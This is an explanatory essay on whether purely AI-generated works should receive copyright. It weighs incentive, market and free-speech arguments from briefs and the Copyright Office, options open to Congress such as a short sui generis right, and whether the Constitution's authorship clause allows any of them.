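Abbott's best argument is that copyright encourages publishing. He cited *Golan v. Holder* (2012), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that gave copyright to foreign works already in the public domain in the United States. The law could not have encouraged anyone to create works that already existed, but the Court accepted that Congress may also use copyright to encourage distribution. Without copyright, a publisher might spend $30,000 printing and advertising an AI-written travel guide, only for a competitor to reprint it a week later. A software company might keep useful AI-written code secret because it could not stop others from copying it.

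These costs are real but unusual. Publishing an AI-generated picture generally means uploading a file. A competitor who reprints the travel guide also helps distribute it, probably at a lower price. And if the publisher's staff checked the guide and rewrote parts of it, the publisher already has a copyright in what they wrote.

### Human artists and the public

The Copyright Office was more worried about the effect on human authors. It thought a flood of AI-generated works could drown out theirs, and that extra legal protection would then work against the purpose of copyright. The Authors Guild had told the Office that such protection would give producers of AI-generated works "unfair leverage" and could destroy the "creative middle class."

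The present rule gives human artists an advantage that these warnings omit: they can sell exclusivity. A company that wants a mascot nobody else may copy has a reason to pay an illustrator, and would have less reason if it could own an AI-generated one. Free AI-generated pictures also compete with the illustrator's work, but they would stay cheap even with copyright, since anyone who didn't want to pay for one could generate another.

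Reimers and Waldfogel noted that when many people create, their work varies a great deal, and an unexpected success sometimes starts a new genre. They worried that cheap, formulaic AI-generated works might crowd out such experiments, but thought AI might also encourage them by letting people try strange ideas more quickly.

Small businesses would gain and lose under either rule, though Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues counted only what they lose without copyright. A café whose AI-generated menu illustration has no copyright can't stop another café from using it, but it can also use any purely AI-generated picture it likes.

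### Would more copyrights chill speech?

Schlafly filed in support of Thaler's petition but raised a concern about copyright in AI output, which would give people who write, draw or compose many more works to avoid copying. He wrote that Google and Microsoft could treat damages as a cost of doing business but individual authors could not, and that publishers would turn down manuscripts if they had any doubt. He added that fair use, which lets people quote or parody a work without permission, is based on the author's implied consent, and that a machine cannot consent.

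The argument that fair use requires consent is weak. The Copyright Act lists four factors for judges to consider, including the purpose of the use and its effect on the market, but consent is not one of them. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the makers of a parody had asked for permission and been refused, and the Supreme Court did not count the refusal against them.

Schlafly's figure of $150,000 per work is only the maximum for willful infringement, and an owner generally can't claim statutory damages without having registered the work before the infringement began. A company with ten million pictures would have to pay a great deal in registration fees before it could use them all to threaten people with such damages.

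His underlying worry is more reasonable. Copyright doesn't forbid making a similar picture by coincidence, but an artist who is sued has to pay a lawyer to make that point. If the internet contained billions of copyrighted AI-generated pictures, an accuser could easily find one that resembled the artist's work and claim that the artist had seen it.

### What the numbers can show

Universal Music Group told the Copyright Office that an estimated 170 million AI-generated tracks threatened to dilute musicians' royalties. Universal has an obvious interest in the matter, and the number of tracks is a poor measure of lost income. Streaming services commonly divide a pool of money according to how often people play each track, so if AI-generated tracks get 2 percent of the plays, they get about 2 percent of the pool, however many tracks there are.

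The figure is better evidence about incentives. People made these tracks even though the Office was refusing to register purely AI-generated material, so they evidently didn't need the promise of a US copyright. The figure can't show how many more they would have made with one.

Copyright in machine-composed music would change who receives some streaming royalties. In the United States, streaming services pay some songwriting royalties through the Mechanical Licensing Collective, under a license that covers copyrighted compositions. If a machine-composed tune had copyright, the copyright owner would be entitled to a share.

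The brief by Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues offered survey figures on the other side. Wondercraft, an AI audio company, found in 2025 that more than 80 percent of its users had used AI in their creative work, and nearly 40 percent used it throughout their projects. An AI company's users are a poor sample of creative people in general. The brief also reported that 89 percent of American small businesses use AI for tasks such as marketing and data analysis. If these figures show anything about copyright, they count against the brief, because people adopted AI quickly under the rule that was supposed to discourage them.

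Reimers and Waldfogel suggested learning from the arrival of digital music. File sharing helped halve revenue from recorded music, but the production of new music held up, probably because digital tools had also made recording and distribution cheaper. This suggests that less protection does not always mean fewer works. The comparison with AI-generated works is loose, because the musicians were human and still had copyright, even if they had trouble enforcing it.

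To isolate the effect of copyright, researchers would need to compare similar markets under different rules, or the same market before and after a change. Britain's planned repeal of its rule might allow such a comparison, but so few people seem to use the rule that the effect may be too small to detect.

### What Congress could do

The Copyright Office's Part 2 report recommended no change to existing law. About half of the more than 10,000 comments the Office received addressed whether AI output can be copyrighted, and the Office wrote that the "vast majority" of those commenters thought existing law was adequate.

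Some commenters proposed a special right outside copyright, called a *sui generis* right, which Congress could make shorter and narrower than copyright. Congress created such rights for computer chip layouts in 1984 and boat hull designs in 1998, both lasting ten years. The Office thought experience with these rights was too limited to be much of a guide for AI, and the Consumer Technology Association warned that such rights can quickly become obsolete.

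A short special right would also leave much of the disclosure problem unsolved. If illustrators got five years of protection for disclosing that AI made a work but could claim a full copyright by hiding it, some would still be tempted to lie.

Another option is to treat someone as the author, as Britain does. Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues compare AI systems to employees, which would give the copyright to the system's user or owner and make them responsible if the work infringed someone else's copyright. They didn't choose between the two, but the choice matters because most people use AI systems that somebody else owns.

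The table shows how these options might apply to a wallpaper company that rents an AI system, has an employee generate 10,000 patterns overnight, and publishes one unedited. The assumptions are that the special right lasts five years and belongs to the user, and that the usual rules on works made for hire apply where someone counts as the author.

| Option | Who would own the pattern | When a rival could copy it |
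|---|---|---|
| No change | Nobody | At once |
| Special right | The wallpaper company | After five years |
| The user counts as the author | The wallpaper company, as the employer | 95 years after publication |
| The system's owner counts as the author | The AI company, unless its terms transfer the copyright | 95 years after publication |

Every option except the first would probably need an act of Congress, since the D.C. Circuit has rejected the work-for-hire theory and left policy to legislators. A bipartisan House task force published a report on AI, with a chapter on intellectual property, shortly before Millett wrote her opinion in March 2025. The Trump administration's brief against Thaler interpreted the current Copyright Act, so it doesn't show what the White House would want from a new one.

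According to Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues, a 2025 Arkansas law recognizes a person who prompts an AI system as the owner of the original output. The law may achieve little, because the Copyright Act generally overrides state laws that grant rights equivalent to copyright. Arkansas could argue that the Act doesn't cover works without an author, but even if that argument succeeded, the state's law would be of little use against someone who copied the work in Texas.

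### Does the Constitution allow it?

The Constitution lets Congress promote progress by giving "Authors and Inventors" exclusive rights in their "Writings and Discoveries" for a limited time. If "Authors" must be human, Congress can't use this power to give copyright to a work that no human authored, however good the policy reasons. The Copyright Office believes "Authors" must be human, and most commenters on the point agreed. Abbott told the Office that the public interest should outweigh any benefit to authors. That describes the clause's purpose fairly, but the clause also specifies the means, which is granting rights to authors.

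If the Constitution requires human authorship, Congress cannot remove that requirement just by amending the Copyright Act. Congress faced the same limit after *Feist v. Rural Telephone*. Some courts had protected directories because compiling them took hard work, but Congress could not restore that protection by statute because the Supreme Court had based its originality requirement on the Constitution. Millett did not decide whether the Constitution would let Congress change the human-authorship requirement, and Schlafly objected that she had nonetheless implied it would.

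Naming the user or owner as the author might not solve the problem. An employer who counts as the author receives rights from the human who created the work, but there may be no author to receive them from when a machine works alone.

Congress might instead rely on its power to regulate interstate commerce. In the *Trade-Mark Cases* (1879), the Supreme Court struck down a trademark law because trademarks are not the writings of authors, and Congress later passed trademark laws under the commerce power. In *United States v. Moghadam* (1999), a federal appeals court relied on the same power to uphold a law against bootleg recordings of live concerts, even though it assumed that an unrecorded performance is not a "writing." But the court also asked whether the law was fundamentally inconsistent with the copyright clause. An opponent of a special right for AI output would argue that such a right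 is inconsistent with the clause, because it would give a machine's owner much of what the Constitution reserves for authors.

A separate right with a short term would therefore be safer than an amendment that called machines authors, though courts might still strike it down. The first person sued under either law would have good reason to challenge it, and investors might wait years to learn whether the law was valid.
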